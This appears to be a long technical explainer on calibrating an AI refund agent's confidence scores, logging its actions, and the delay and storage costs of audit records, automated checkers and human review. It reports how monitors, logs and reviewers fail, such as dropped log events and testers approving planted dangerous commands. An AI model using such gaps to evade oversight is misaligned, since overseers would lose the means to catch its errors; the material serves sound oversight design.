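For example, suppose the search finds the right policy in 95% of runs and the decision is right in 95% of runs. When the policy is right, the decision is right 99% of the time. Both steps then succeed in 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%, of runs. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 90%, which is too low because wrong decisions mostly follow wrong policies. To estimate the 99%, the shop needs records of whole runs in which someone has checked both steps.

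It also has to define a correct step. In run 7F31, the search went wrong, and the decision step applied the policy it received. The decision step was correct if its job was to apply that policy, but wrong if its job was to reach the decision the shop's rules required. If the agent could notice an error and search again, some runs would succeed despite a wrong step, so the success rate could be higher than 0.95.

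Lin and colleagues measured how errors cluster in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by typing commands. They counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from its goal. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no errors through step 20, but 62% had none. At 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the true figure was 27%. Multiplication underestimated the share of error-free runs because errors clustered in the same runs.

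Multiplying the model's stated confidences can have the opposite result, because each is already too high. In a separate experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. The ECE was 0.16–0.20 for single answers and 0.36–0.53 for the product of the four confidences. Overconfidence at each step had about ten times as much effect as any dependence between the answers.

A combined score can also appear to work for the wrong reason. Matsnev used a product of GPT-5.1's stated confidences to predict which ALFWorld runs would succeed, and the AUROC was 0.90–0.96. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92–0.94. Failed runs tend to be longer, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product, whatever the numbers mean. (The paper's printed formula takes a root that would remove most of this effect, so the figures probably come from the plain product.)

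### Stated confidence and the step number

Since a run's length can predict its outcome, Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's stated confidence adds any predictive information. At every step, they asked the agent for the probability that the whole run would succeed. They compared its answers with a simple statistical model that used only the step number, which any monitor can see during the run.

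The tests used four models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the same 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several articles, in at most six steps. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did household tasks in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps, in 512 and 416 runs. These are the results for the three open-weight models, with all steps pooled:

| Model and task | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Step number: ECE | Step number: AUROC |
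|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.046 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.021 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

In the household tasks, the step number was clearly better on both measures. Successful runs finished early and failing ones continued towards the limit, so a high step number predicted failure. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is worse than guessing because its stated confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed.

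The results on questions were more favourable to the agents. Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini's stated confidence was clearly better than the step number, partly because its runs were so short that the step number was almost useless (an AUROC of 0.495). But Gemini was overconfident at every step, with an ECE of 0.248. It answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse at predicting its own success.

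All four models were overconfident late in their runs. An average over all steps can hide this. At the first step, Qwen2.5-32B's stated chance of success was 17 percentage points too low, and by the sixth it was 32 points too high. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B went from 12 points too low over the first ten steps to 42 points too high over the last ten. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting, for each stage of a run, how far the stated chance was from the actual success rate and in which direction.

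The study also measured confidence at the first wrong action in household runs, where both models averaged about 0.85. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 10% of the runs that contained an error and Llama in 8%, so the agents were confident at the point where a warning would have been most useful.

The long runs came from small models in one simulated environment, so they are weak evidence of how a current leading model would do on a long task. The step number also wouldn't help the shop, because its agent always takes five steps. A better baseline for the shop would use facts available before the run, such as the order's value, the type of product and the courier. If stated confidence can't predict correct refunds better than that baseline, storing it adds little evidence about whether a refund was right.

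### Learning from past outcomes

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method that learns a confidence score from completed runs. It turns the token probabilities of a whole run into 48 features. Some describe how the probabilities change between steps or vary within a step, some the first and last steps, and others the run's structure, such as the number of steps. A logistic regression then multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. One version drops the features that contribute little.

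Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks. These results compare the smaller version with the agent's stated confidence on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and very difficult expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE):

| Benchmark | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Learned score: ECE | Learned score: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
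| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.068 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.614 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, the learned score was better at both calibration and ranking. On HLE, the ECE fell by 95% but the AUROC barely changed, so most of the improvement may have come from learning that agents rarely get those questions right. An AI model graded the answers and disagreed with human experts 5–10% of the time, so an ECE of 0.031 measures calibration against the grader's labels more than against the truth.

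Zhang and colleagues also trained the estimator on one benchmark and applied it to another. An estimator trained on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082 for one trained on HotpotQA itself. But an estimator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an ECE of 0.46–0.50 on HLE, against 0.03–0.07 for one trained on HLE. The AUROC was almost the same either way, so the transferred scores still put the runs in much the same order, but their values no longer matched the success rate.

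The shop could train such an estimator if its supplier released token probabilities and an accountant labelled a few hundred refunds. The estimator would have to leave out anything from the payment step, because a score that used the whole run would arrive after the shop had paid the refund.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained the agent itself to state better confidence scores. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each ALFWorld task six times and stated its chance of success at every step. The training rewarded success and also gave each stated chance c a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. This second reward is highest on average when the agent states its true chance of success. If the true chance is 0.2, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, while stating 0.5 earns 0.75.

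Across four versions of the reward, the expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Training that rewarded only the correct format left the error at 0.43. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, roughly one in five.

Hathidara states that much of the drop came from learning the base rate. Failed runs have more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. The agent's average stated confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, much closer to that figure. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but an agent that always stated 0.057 would have scored about 0.054, so at least one version was hardly better than a constant.

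Ranking did improve somewhat. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to 56–66%. But the agent had mainly learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. Hathidara detected no gain in distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task in ALFWorld, although a second text-based environment, TextWorld, did show one in the first few steps. Each version had only one training run, so the differences between them may not be reliable.

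### What to store beside the number

The record of run 7F31 already contains the scoring method and the date of the last calibration check, but not what the check compared the scores with or which refunds it covered.

The missing *event* matters because 0.95 could be the probability that the model repeats its answer, that this step is correct, or that the whole run ends correctly. Other people also need to be able to check whether the event occurred. "The refund is right" is too vague because it could mean that the agent followed the policy it received or that the shop owed the money. The record should also include the step at which the software calculated the score, since the same agent can be underconfident early in a run and overconfident later.

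The *calibration data* matters because a score can be accurate for one set of cases and badly wrong for another, as the transfer from MMLU-Pro to HLE showed. The shop should store which runs it used, who judged them, which versions of the model and prompt were running, and how many decisions at each score were right. If it rescaled the scores, it should also keep the original numbers and the formula.

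With invented values, the extra fields might look like this:

| Field | Entry for run 7F31 |
|---|---|
| Event predicted | An accountant applying the policy in force on the day would also refund in full |
| Time of scoring | After the decision, before payment |
| Calibration data | 400 refund decisions from June to August 2026, all checked by one accountant |
| Result at this score | 100 decisions scored 0.95; 94 were right |
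| Conditions | Same model, prompt and temperature; current policy in the search index throughout |

If the true rate of right decisions were 95%, a sample of 100 would usually contain between 91 and 99 right decisions, so 94 is consistent with good calibration but doesn't establish it precisely. Higher scores need more checking to confirm. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of decisions are right takes 299 checked decisions with no errors, by the calculation that Ruan and colleagues use for their own guarantees.

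The accountant would learn from the last row why the score failed. All 400 refunds in the calibration data came from runs with the current policy, so the shop had no evidence of what a score of 0.95 meant when the search returned last year's policy.

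## How much time and storage does recording take?

The record of run 7F31 has more than 20 fields, and the shop writes 24,000 like it a day. How much time this adds depends on whether the agent has to wait for each write. The records need more or less storage depending mostly on how much of the model's input text the shop keeps.

### Delay, capacity and the slowest cases

*Latency* is how long one run takes, which is ten seconds for a refund. *Throughput* is how many runs the system completes in a given time, here 1,000 an hour. Recording can increase latency without reducing throughput. If it added a full second to every refund, the shop could still handle 1,000 an hour, with about 3.1 refunds in progress on average instead of 2.8.

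Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a recording time of 48 microseconds per event. At that rate, recording a refund's five events adds 0.24 milliseconds, or about 0.002% of the ten seconds the refund takes. A single recorder writing events one after another could handle at most about 20,800 events per second, and the shop produces 1.4 per second.

That limit is optimistic because it is based on the median of 48 microseconds, which doesn't reflect *tail latency*, the time taken by the slowest cases (usually given as the 95th or 99th percentile). This recorder pauses for up to 30 milliseconds when it seals a batch of 100 events. Unless a separate program does the sealing, these pauses raise the average to about 350 microseconds and lower the limit to about 2,900 events a second. Only 1 event in 100 is slow, but each refund has five events, so 1 refund in 20 is affected.

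### Measurements on working agents

In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced eight ready-made agents that do jobs such as coding, web research and customer service. The agents mostly used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a server with two NVIDIA H100 chips. Tracing added 0.1% to the time per request, which would be 10 milliseconds for a 10-second refund. The agents' own behaviour affected the time far more, and for one agent the 95th percentile was 6.6 times the median. The long runs came mainly from agents that had stopped making progress but kept calling the model and tools.

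In *Persona—Execution Separation*, Xi (2026) timed the access check, the scan for confidential data and the audit write around each action. In a test program that kept its log in memory, these took 0.18–0.22 milliseconds a run, at most 0.008% of the total time. Xi also measured a pilot product for financial institutions that wrote its log to a database. There, one audit write took a median of 6.34 milliseconds, over 100 times as long as a write to memory. The checks and writes together took 69.4 milliseconds of a 62.9-second run (0.11%) in one mode and 41.0 milliseconds of a 52.1-second run (0.08%) in another.

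In the first of these modes, ten runs involved 130 scans for confidential data and only 20 audit writes, so most of the delay came from scanning. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites other published figures that show the same contrast, with a median of 8.3 milliseconds to scan an action beforehand and 48 microseconds to log it.

Xi timed the parts separately and added up the times because the model's response time varied too much to show the difference between runs with and without those parts. Xi also tested 50 actions at once, but each had its own log, so the result doesn't cover many agents competing to write to the same log.

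Starting a recorder can take longer than recording all the events in a run. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that adds 0.41–0.55 milliseconds per intercepted call, plus a fixed 4.56 seconds per recorded run on the project's cloud machine. Part of the fixed time is spent loading software libraries so that the recorder can attach to them. If the shop started a new program for every refund, a ten-second refund would take almost fifteen seconds. If one program kept running and handled many refunds, the fixed delay would occur only once.

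### Writing in the background

Tracing software usually records events without making the agent wait. The agent's program puts each event in a queue in memory, which takes microseconds, and continues working. A background thread empties the queue every few seconds and sends the events in one batch to a disk or another server.

If the program crashes, it loses whatever is still in the queue. If the shop's recorder empties its queue every five seconds, a crash would lose up to about seven events, spread over the refunds in progress. If one of them was a payment, the customer has the money but the trace stops at the decision. Events that have reached the operating system survive a crash of the program, but a power cut can still erase them unless the program has forced them onto the disk, which is called a *flush*. Flushing is slow, so recorders are often set to do it rarely.

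Events can also disappear without a crash. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested several programs writing to one log at the same time. Two writers lost 9.7% of the records, and eight lost 31.3%. Making each writer lock the file and flush every record stopped the losses, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. The shop usually has about three refunds in progress, which would rarely write at the same instant, but its log still needs a lock or a single program that does all the writing.

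### Waiting for the record

The alternative is to hold an action until its record is on disk. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that does this and reports tests on a laptop. With 256 programs sending events at once, the system recorded 195,393 events a second, and 99% of them took no more than 3.06 milliseconds. It reached this rate because events that arrive together share one flush to disk. Each program waited about 1.3 milliseconds per event, so one program alone, with the same wait, would have recorded fewer than 800 a second. The laptop's virtual disk may have confirmed some flushes before they happened, so these figures could overstate the system's speed.

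The full sequence, from proposing an action to committing it, took a median of 5.39 milliseconds with one workflow in progress, 13.46 with eight and 65.90 with 256. Most of that time went on reading the log to establish the facts behind each decision, rather than on writing.

Arslan also ran the system with a real model on invented loan applications. In the first test, the system added a median of 111 milliseconds per application, while the model took a median of 1,351 milliseconds. This added about 8% to the model's time, far more than the fractions of a percent that Xi and the XPerf researchers measured. The same delay would add only about 1% to a ten-second refund.

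### When the recorder fails

Eventually the disk will fill up or the recording server will stop responding. A buffer can hold records during a short failure. The XPerf researchers gave their tracing server a 1 GB buffer, which would hold about 217 of their average traces, or 13 minutes of the shop's runs. It would hold 16 days of refunds at 512 bytes an event. Once the buffer is full, the agent must either continue without being recorded (*failing open*) or stop (*failing closed*).

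NovaFabric fails open, meaning that an error in the recorder never reaches the agent. Seyedkazemi Ardebili wanted developers to be able to attach it to any agent without putting the agent's work at risk. Its queues have a fixed size, and it counts the events it drops. Without that count, nobody could tell whether an hour with few records was quiet or had lost events.

Janus fails closed, meaning it doesn't release an action if it can't save the record. This protects the evidence only as well as the storage does. Arslan killed the main server during a series of writes and switched to its copy. The copy was ready in 185 milliseconds, but it lacked one of the 40 writes that the main server had confirmed, and the log still passed verification.

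If the recorder fails, the refund agent could keep reading orders, because reading changes nothing. It should hold each payment until it can be recorded, because a delayed refund does little harm, while an unrecorded one may be impossible to explain later. During an hour's outage, 1,000 customers would get their money late. If payments continued without a recorder, a dishonest employee could also hide them by filling the disk first. An agent that shuts off a leaking gas pipe should act even without a recorder, because a delay could do more damage than a missing record.

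### Short decisions and busy machines

Recording adds little to the total time of a refund because a refund is slow. The proportion is much larger for a fast automated decision. If a fixed rule takes only 50 microseconds to accept or reject a trade, adding 48 microseconds of recording nearly doubles its time. A processor that did nothing else would drop from 20,000 decisions a second to about 10,200.

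*WasmLens* (2026) reports how much tracing slowed an application made of small compiled components that call one another. When requests were sent one at a time, each took 238 microseconds without tracing, 300 with tracing added by hand and 454 with tracing added automatically. Under load, the hand-traced version kept 79–88% of the untraced throughput and the automatically traced version kept 51–60%. Tracing added a roughly fixed time to each call between components, however long the called component then ran. The test covered one application on one machine.

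How much recording slows a system also depends on how busy the processor is. *uringscope* (2026) measured a tool that monitors a Linux interface for reading and writing data. Each observation took 583 nanoseconds. When the processor was fully busy with 810,000 operations a second, monitoring cut throughput by 31.9%. When the storage device was the bottleneck, the extra work mostly used otherwise idle processor time. The refund agent spends nearly all of its ten seconds waiting for the model and the courier, so its processor has plenty of idle time.

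Ordinary web services fall between these extremes. In *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025), two tracing tools added 0.7–4.4 milliseconds to the average request under generated load, and a third added 3.0–8.3 milliseconds.

Google had met the problem much earlier. In 2010 it published measurements of its in-house tracing system on a group of web search servers, where a single query uses many machines:

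| Share of requests traced | Change in average latency | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.4% | −0.73% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.1% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.2% | −0.06% |

(The measurement error was 2.5% for latency and 0.15% for throughput, so the last two rows show no clear effect.)

Tracing every request made Google's searches noticeably slower but barely reduced the number its servers could handle. Google therefore traced about 1 request in 1,024. Its engineers also noted that services with only dozens of requests a second could trace them all. The shop handles about one refund every four seconds, well below that rate.

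### What takes up the space

A compact event takes a few hundred bytes in every system with a reported figure. Google's system averaged 426 bytes per event. Arslan stored 100 million events in 46 GiB, or about 494 bytes each. *Soei* (2026), which records the work of coding agents, stored 42,398 events from five months of one developer's activity in 15 MB, or about 354 bytes each. *CascadeLedger* (2026), an audit tool for systems that use several language models, needed 1,168 bytes for a request with about four events.

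The traces that Wang, Zhou and colleagues collected averaged 4.6 MB a request, and the largest was 27.46 MB. Here is what the shop would store at each size, with an estimate in the middle for a refund whose model calls contain 10,000 tokens in total, at about four bytes of text per token:

| Stored for each run | Per run | Per day (24,000 runs) | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five compact events | 2.6 KB | 61 MB | 11 GB |
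| Full text of the model calls | 40 KB | 1 GB | 176 GB |
| Trace of the average XPerf size | 4.6 MB | 110 GB | 20 TB |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 1,800 because they hold different things. A compact event records what happened in digests and short fields, such as the action, the result of a check and the approval. The XPerf traces hold the numeric ID of every token into and out of the model, because they are meant to replay exactly the same work on another server.

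A trace that stores every model call in full also stores the same text repeatedly. A coding agent's tenth call, for example, usually contains everything from the first nine. One research agent in the study made about 15 calls per request, with prompts averaging 38,800 tokens, so its typical trace had to hold more than half a million token numbers. A refund needs only a few short calls, so 110 GB a day is an overestimate for the shop.

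A larger trace isn't necessarily a better lineage record. The XPerf traces don't store the arguments of tool calls as separate fields, and they probably don't include the name of the person who approved the agent's spending limit. The compact record can hold both, but not the text the engineer needs to rerun a decision.

The shop could fit even the middle row's 176 GB on an ordinary laptop's disk. A company with many long-running agents would need more storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that a million runs a day, with 1,000 events each, would produce half a terabyte of compact records daily, not counting stored prompts.

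### Storing less

*Sampling* keeps the traces of only some runs. Google's system sampled by trace identifier, so it kept or discarded each trace whole. Its engineers argued that on a busy service, any pattern worth noticing will appear thousands of times, so a small sample will include it.

That is true of slow servers but not of disputes. At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,024, the shop would keep traces of about 23 refunds a day. It would have traces of about eight of the 8,000 claims decided under the old policy. These might be enough for the engineer to discover the wrong file, but not to list the other claims. The shop would almost certainly have no record of the decision about the customer in run 7F31.

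Another approach is to record lightly all the time and in detail only when something looks wrong. *LatencyPrism* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Alibaba runs on thousands of chips that serve AI models. Its permanent monitor lowers throughput by less than 0.5% and adds less than 0.1% to latency. Detailed tracing adds about 7% overhead, so operators turn it on only when needed. The system looks for unusual delays, and the mistaken refund would not have triggered a detailed trace because it took ten seconds, like all the others. A check for low confidence would have missed it too, because its confidence score was 0.95.

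The shop would do better to keep a compact record of every run and store repeated text only once. Thousands of runs use the same prompt and policy passage, so the shop can store each of these under its digest and put only the digest in the individual records. The customer's message and the courier's reply differ from run to run, so the shop has to store them for every run or lose them.

Keeping less text also reduces the damage if the log leaks. *Soei* reports finding strings that looked like passwords or access keys in the raw logs of 16 out of 45 coding sessions. The agents had repeated secrets in their messages and passed them to tools. A filter that ran before anything reached the disk kept all of these strings out of the compact log.

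However, a digest doesn't always hide the data it was calculated from. Order numbers at the shop have five digits, so anyone can calculate the digests of all 100,000 possibilities in about a second and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the shop can add a long random value to each order number before calculating the digest, and store that value elsewhere. If it later deletes the value, nobody can test guesses against the digest.

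### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

The shop also has to decide how long to keep everything. Compact records are small enough to keep for years, well beyond the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems. The shop could delete the full text sooner, once the complaint period ends, unless a dispute is already open.

Some records may have to be deleted because they contain personal data. EU data protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask a company to erase their data, though the company may keep what it needs for legal claims. A refund record, for example, contains a name, an order and perhaps a signature. Erasing those details conflicts with the purpose of a tamper-evident log, which is supposed to expose removals.

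One way to satisfy both demands is to keep personal text out of the chain of events. The chain holds a digest of the text, and the text itself is stored separately, so it can be deleted without breaking any links. After that, an auditor can still verify that an event existed at that point but can no longer read the text.

Another way is *cryptographic erasure*, in which the shop encrypts each event and later destroys the key. This makes backup copies unreadable at the same time. It is easy to get wrong. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the software calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recalculate an event's key after it is deleted. Destroying the batch key works, but with 100 events in a batch it would also make about 19 other refunds unreadable, unless the shop had first saved their keys under a new one. Bindschaedler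 and colleagues say that whether this meets the GDPR's requirements depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps data, and whether the unencrypted details still point to a person.

Lawsuits also complicate deletion, because a company that expects one must stop deleting relevant evidence. This is called a *legal hold*. NovaFabric has an experimental feature that encrypts each person's personal data with a separate key and erases the data by destroying the key. Since the key covers all of a person's runs, the software can't yet preserve one run and erase the rest. Its holds therefore apply to the entire collection of records, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists narrower holds as future work. If the shop used NovaFabric today, a lawsuit over one refund would delay every other customer's erasure request.

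## What does it cost to check decisions before they take effect?

Recording run 7F31 added less than a millisecond to the refund, but a record can't stop a payment. A check before action can, because the agent has to wait for the result. That wait may be under a millisecond for a fixed rule or several hours for a busy reviewer, and a slower check isn't always a better one:

| Check | Typical delay | Would it have stopped the refund in run 7F31? |
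|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Under 1 ms | Yes, if it compared the policy's end date with the date of the refund |
| Content scan | 0.2–50 ms | No, because the text contained nothing suspicious |
| Second model | 0.15–20 s | Only if it received the current policy |
| Repeated sampling | As long as the slowest answer, if all run at once | Not by itself, because 19 of 20 answers chose "refund" |
| Human approval | Minutes to hours | Only if the clerk looked up the current policy |

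### Rules, scans and second models

A fixed rule compares a few fields with set values, for example to refuse any refund over €100. In a small test, *AgentWall* (2026) took an average of 0.198 milliseconds to apply such rules, and at most 0.745 milliseconds. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) reports about 0.24 milliseconds for a content scan, which searches text for patterns such as card numbers. A trained classifier typically needs 10–50 milliseconds, according to *Parallax* (2026), although the one in that system took 1.9 seconds because of slow supporting software.

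A second model can check things that pattern matching can't, such as whether the customer agreed to a store credit. The delay it adds depends largely on how much text it generates. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compared two such models on an agent that took 3.75 seconds per step. One output only "safe" or "unsafe" and took 0.15 seconds. The other output a reason, and sometimes a question for the user, and took 1.57 seconds.

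Overhead also depends on the number of checks. In *StepGuard* (2026), each check took only 0.6 seconds, and checking took up 7% of the total task time. *AgentBouncer* (2026) called a model 7.8 times per coding task, which lengthened the average task from 60 seconds to 108 and raised its cost by 38%. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a system that reasoned about every small movement of a simulated robot added 22.81 seconds per episode.

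The test closest to the refund agent is *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which added a second model to simulated airline customer service. Before any action that changes something, this model checks it against the whole conversation and the company's policy. Read-only actions go through unchecked. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker, the share of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58%. A check took a median of 7.9 seconds, and an agent handling one task at a time would finish 79.5 tasks an hour, compared with 111.1 without checks. With a smaller model as the checker, the median fell to 2.6 seconds and the rate rose to 109.8 tasks an hour.

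One 7.9-second check would lengthen a refund from 10 seconds to about 18, but it wouldn't reduce the number of refunds the shop handles in an hour. The checker would need its own copy of the current policy, because if it received the passage the agent had retrieved, it would probably approve the mistaken refund too.

The checkers also made mistakes. One accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, although the card's balance was too low. Another rejected a customer's clear confirmation because it wasn't the single word "yes".

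Sending a second model only the cases that faster checks can't settle can save time. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a small classifier first examines the provenance of each value the agent is about to use, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an email. A lookup then compares doubtful values with those in earlier legitimate runs. Only 3.1% of actions reached the second model, so the average delay per run fell from 2.40 seconds to 0.073 seconds. The combined system blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs, making it about as accurate as the second model alone. Provenance records can make checks faster as well as help investigators later.

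Faster checks can also block more legitimate work. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reviewed a normal task in 1.33 seconds, compared with 4.80 seconds for a model that judged each request separately. Neither check let an attack succeed, but the agent completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the faster check and 57 with the slower one.

### The price of repeated answers

The shop calculates its confidence score by asking the same question 20 times, so it pays for 20,000 decision answers an hour instead of 1,000. The cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of answers. Suppliers can avoid reprocessing the prompt each time by keeping the processed version in memory, but the model still has to generate every answer. Generating the answers also causes most of the delay. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) found that comparing them afterwards added little.

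If one answer takes t seconds and the supplier allows m at once, the wait is roughly

⌈k/m⌉ × t,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The decision in run 7F31 took three seconds. Twenty answers would take 60 seconds one after another, 12 seconds in groups of five, and about three seconds all at once.

Even when the calls run in parallel, the software has to wait for the slowest answer. If 1 answer in 20 is unusually slow, a set of 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one slow answer. The shop would also need capacity for about 17 decision calls at once on average, and it could exceed the supplier's limit when several claims arrived together.

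Other scoring methods need a different number of calls. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) says semantic entropy typically uses 5 to 20 answers, while a probe needs no extra answers. Some methods ask the model for an answer and then ask it to rate that answer. Repeating this k times takes 2k calls, and each rating has to wait for its answer, as *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. For the shop, that would mean 40 calls per refund and at least two rounds of waiting.

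### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose p is the probability that a decision is right, L is the loss if a wrong one goes through, and R is the cost of having a person review it. Without a review, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If the reviewer catches every error, a review is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > R, which is the same as p < 1 − R/L.

A clerk who earns €30 an hour and takes two minutes per case costs the shop €1 per review. For a €48 refund, the threshold is 1 − 1/48, or about 0.979. It is 0.90 for a €10 refund and 0.99 for a €100 refund. A single threshold for all refunds would therefore be wrong for most of them.

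The refund in run 7F31 had a score of 0.95 and an expected loss of 0.05 × €48 = €2.40. By this rule, the shop should have sent it to a clerk, but it had waived checks for everything under €100 because it had too few clerks.

If the clerk catches only a share d of the errors, the left side of the rule becomes (1 − p) × d × L. At a score of 0.95, reviewing a €48 refund pays only if the clerk catches at least 42% of the errors. Any correct refunds that the clerk refuses add to the cost of the review.

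The rule also depends on calibration. Suppose a different scoring method gives some €48 refunds a score of 0.98 when only 90% of them are right. These scores fall just above the threshold, so the agent pays the refunds without a check. The true expected loss is €4.80 per refund, which a €1 review would have prevented. If 200 refunds an hour are overscored this way, the shop loses €760 an hour more than if it had reviewed them.

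If the score is 0.90 when 99% of the refunds are right, the shop reviews all of them, although the expected loss is only €0.48 each. This wastes €0.52 a case, or €104 an hour at 200 refunds an hour. The reviews also need seven clerks, who then have less time for refunds that are more likely to be wrong.

A score based on 20 answers is too coarse for a threshold of 0.979, because it can be 0.95 or 1.00 but nothing in between. The shop would therefore review every €48 refund unless all 20 answers agreed. A model that outputs "refund" 98% of the time would give 20 matching answers in only 67% of cases, so chance alone would send the other third to a clerk. Distinguishing 0.98 from 0.97 takes at least 100 answers.

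The shop may also have too few clerks to follow the rule. In its calibration data, a quarter of decisions scored 0.95. If all refunds were for €48, it would have to review at least 250 an hour, which needs nine clerks. With fewer than nine, it should review the cases with the highest expected loss.

### A queue of refunds

If the shop sends 5% of its 1,000 refunds an hour to one reviewer and each review takes two minutes, 50 cases arrive each hour but the reviewer can finish only 30. The backlog grows by 20 an hour, so 160 customers are waiting after an eight-hour shift. The last would wait more than five hours, even if no new cases arrived.

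Two reviewers can finish 60 cases an hour, so they keep up, but customers still wait because cases arrive unevenly. A standard model called M/M/2 estimates how long. It assumes that:

- cases arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate;
- review times vary randomly around their average, following an exponential distribution;
- two equally fast reviewers share one queue and take the oldest case first;
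- nobody leaves the queue, and the reviewers never take a break or slow down.

If s is the average review time and ρ (rho) is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use, the mean wait before a review starts is

W = s × ρ² / (1 − ρ²).

Here s is two minutes and ρ is 50/60, or 0.833. The mean wait is 2 × 0.694 / 0.306, or about 4.5 minutes. The wait and the review together add about six and a half minutes to the usual ten seconds for an escalated refund. The other 95% of refunds have no extra delay.

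The wait is very sensitive to small changes:

| Situation | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| 5% escalated, two reviewers, two minutes a case | 4.5 minutes |
| A third reviewer joins | 27 seconds |
| 5.5% escalated | 10.5 minutes |
| 6% escalated | Grows without limit |
| Each review takes 20 seconds longer | 40 minutes |

(The three-reviewer figure uses the corresponding formula for M/M/3.)

The last row is the most worrying because the mean wait becomes about nine times longer when a clerk spends an extra 20 seconds looking up the current policy, so a manager who watches only the queue will want faster reviews. Real waits would differ from these figures. They would be shorter if review times varied less than in the model, and could be longer if a bad day for the courier sent many claims at once.

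### How well people review

The calculations so far leave out reviewer fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. The study is a simulation using 125 actions by coding agents, which Turan labelled by hand and a language model scored for risk. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

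When a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews had to check every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% got through. Above 64%, the harm from tiring the reviewer exceeded the benefit of checking more actions.

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue formula. The study had three AI personas label the actions, and they agreed only moderately on which were risky. It did not test human reviewers. If the formula applied to the shop, each of its two clerks would review 25 cases an hour and reach the 20% minimum after 65 cases, just over two and a half hours into the shift.

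Approval rates are also high among people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to act, and the company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. These figures don't prove that users were careless, since most requests are probably harmless. To measure how carefully users check requests, someone has to plant one that a careful person would refuse.

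Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed permission requests. During each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

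This is strong evidence that people approve dangerous requests, but weaker evidence about fatigue. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures compare different people. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and Anthropic sells the product that includes the classifier. Still, the early figure is far below the perfect performance Turan assumes for a fresh reviewer. If a clerk caught 13.6% of errors, reviewing a €48 refund with a score of 0.95 would cost the shop €1 and save it about €0.33 on average.

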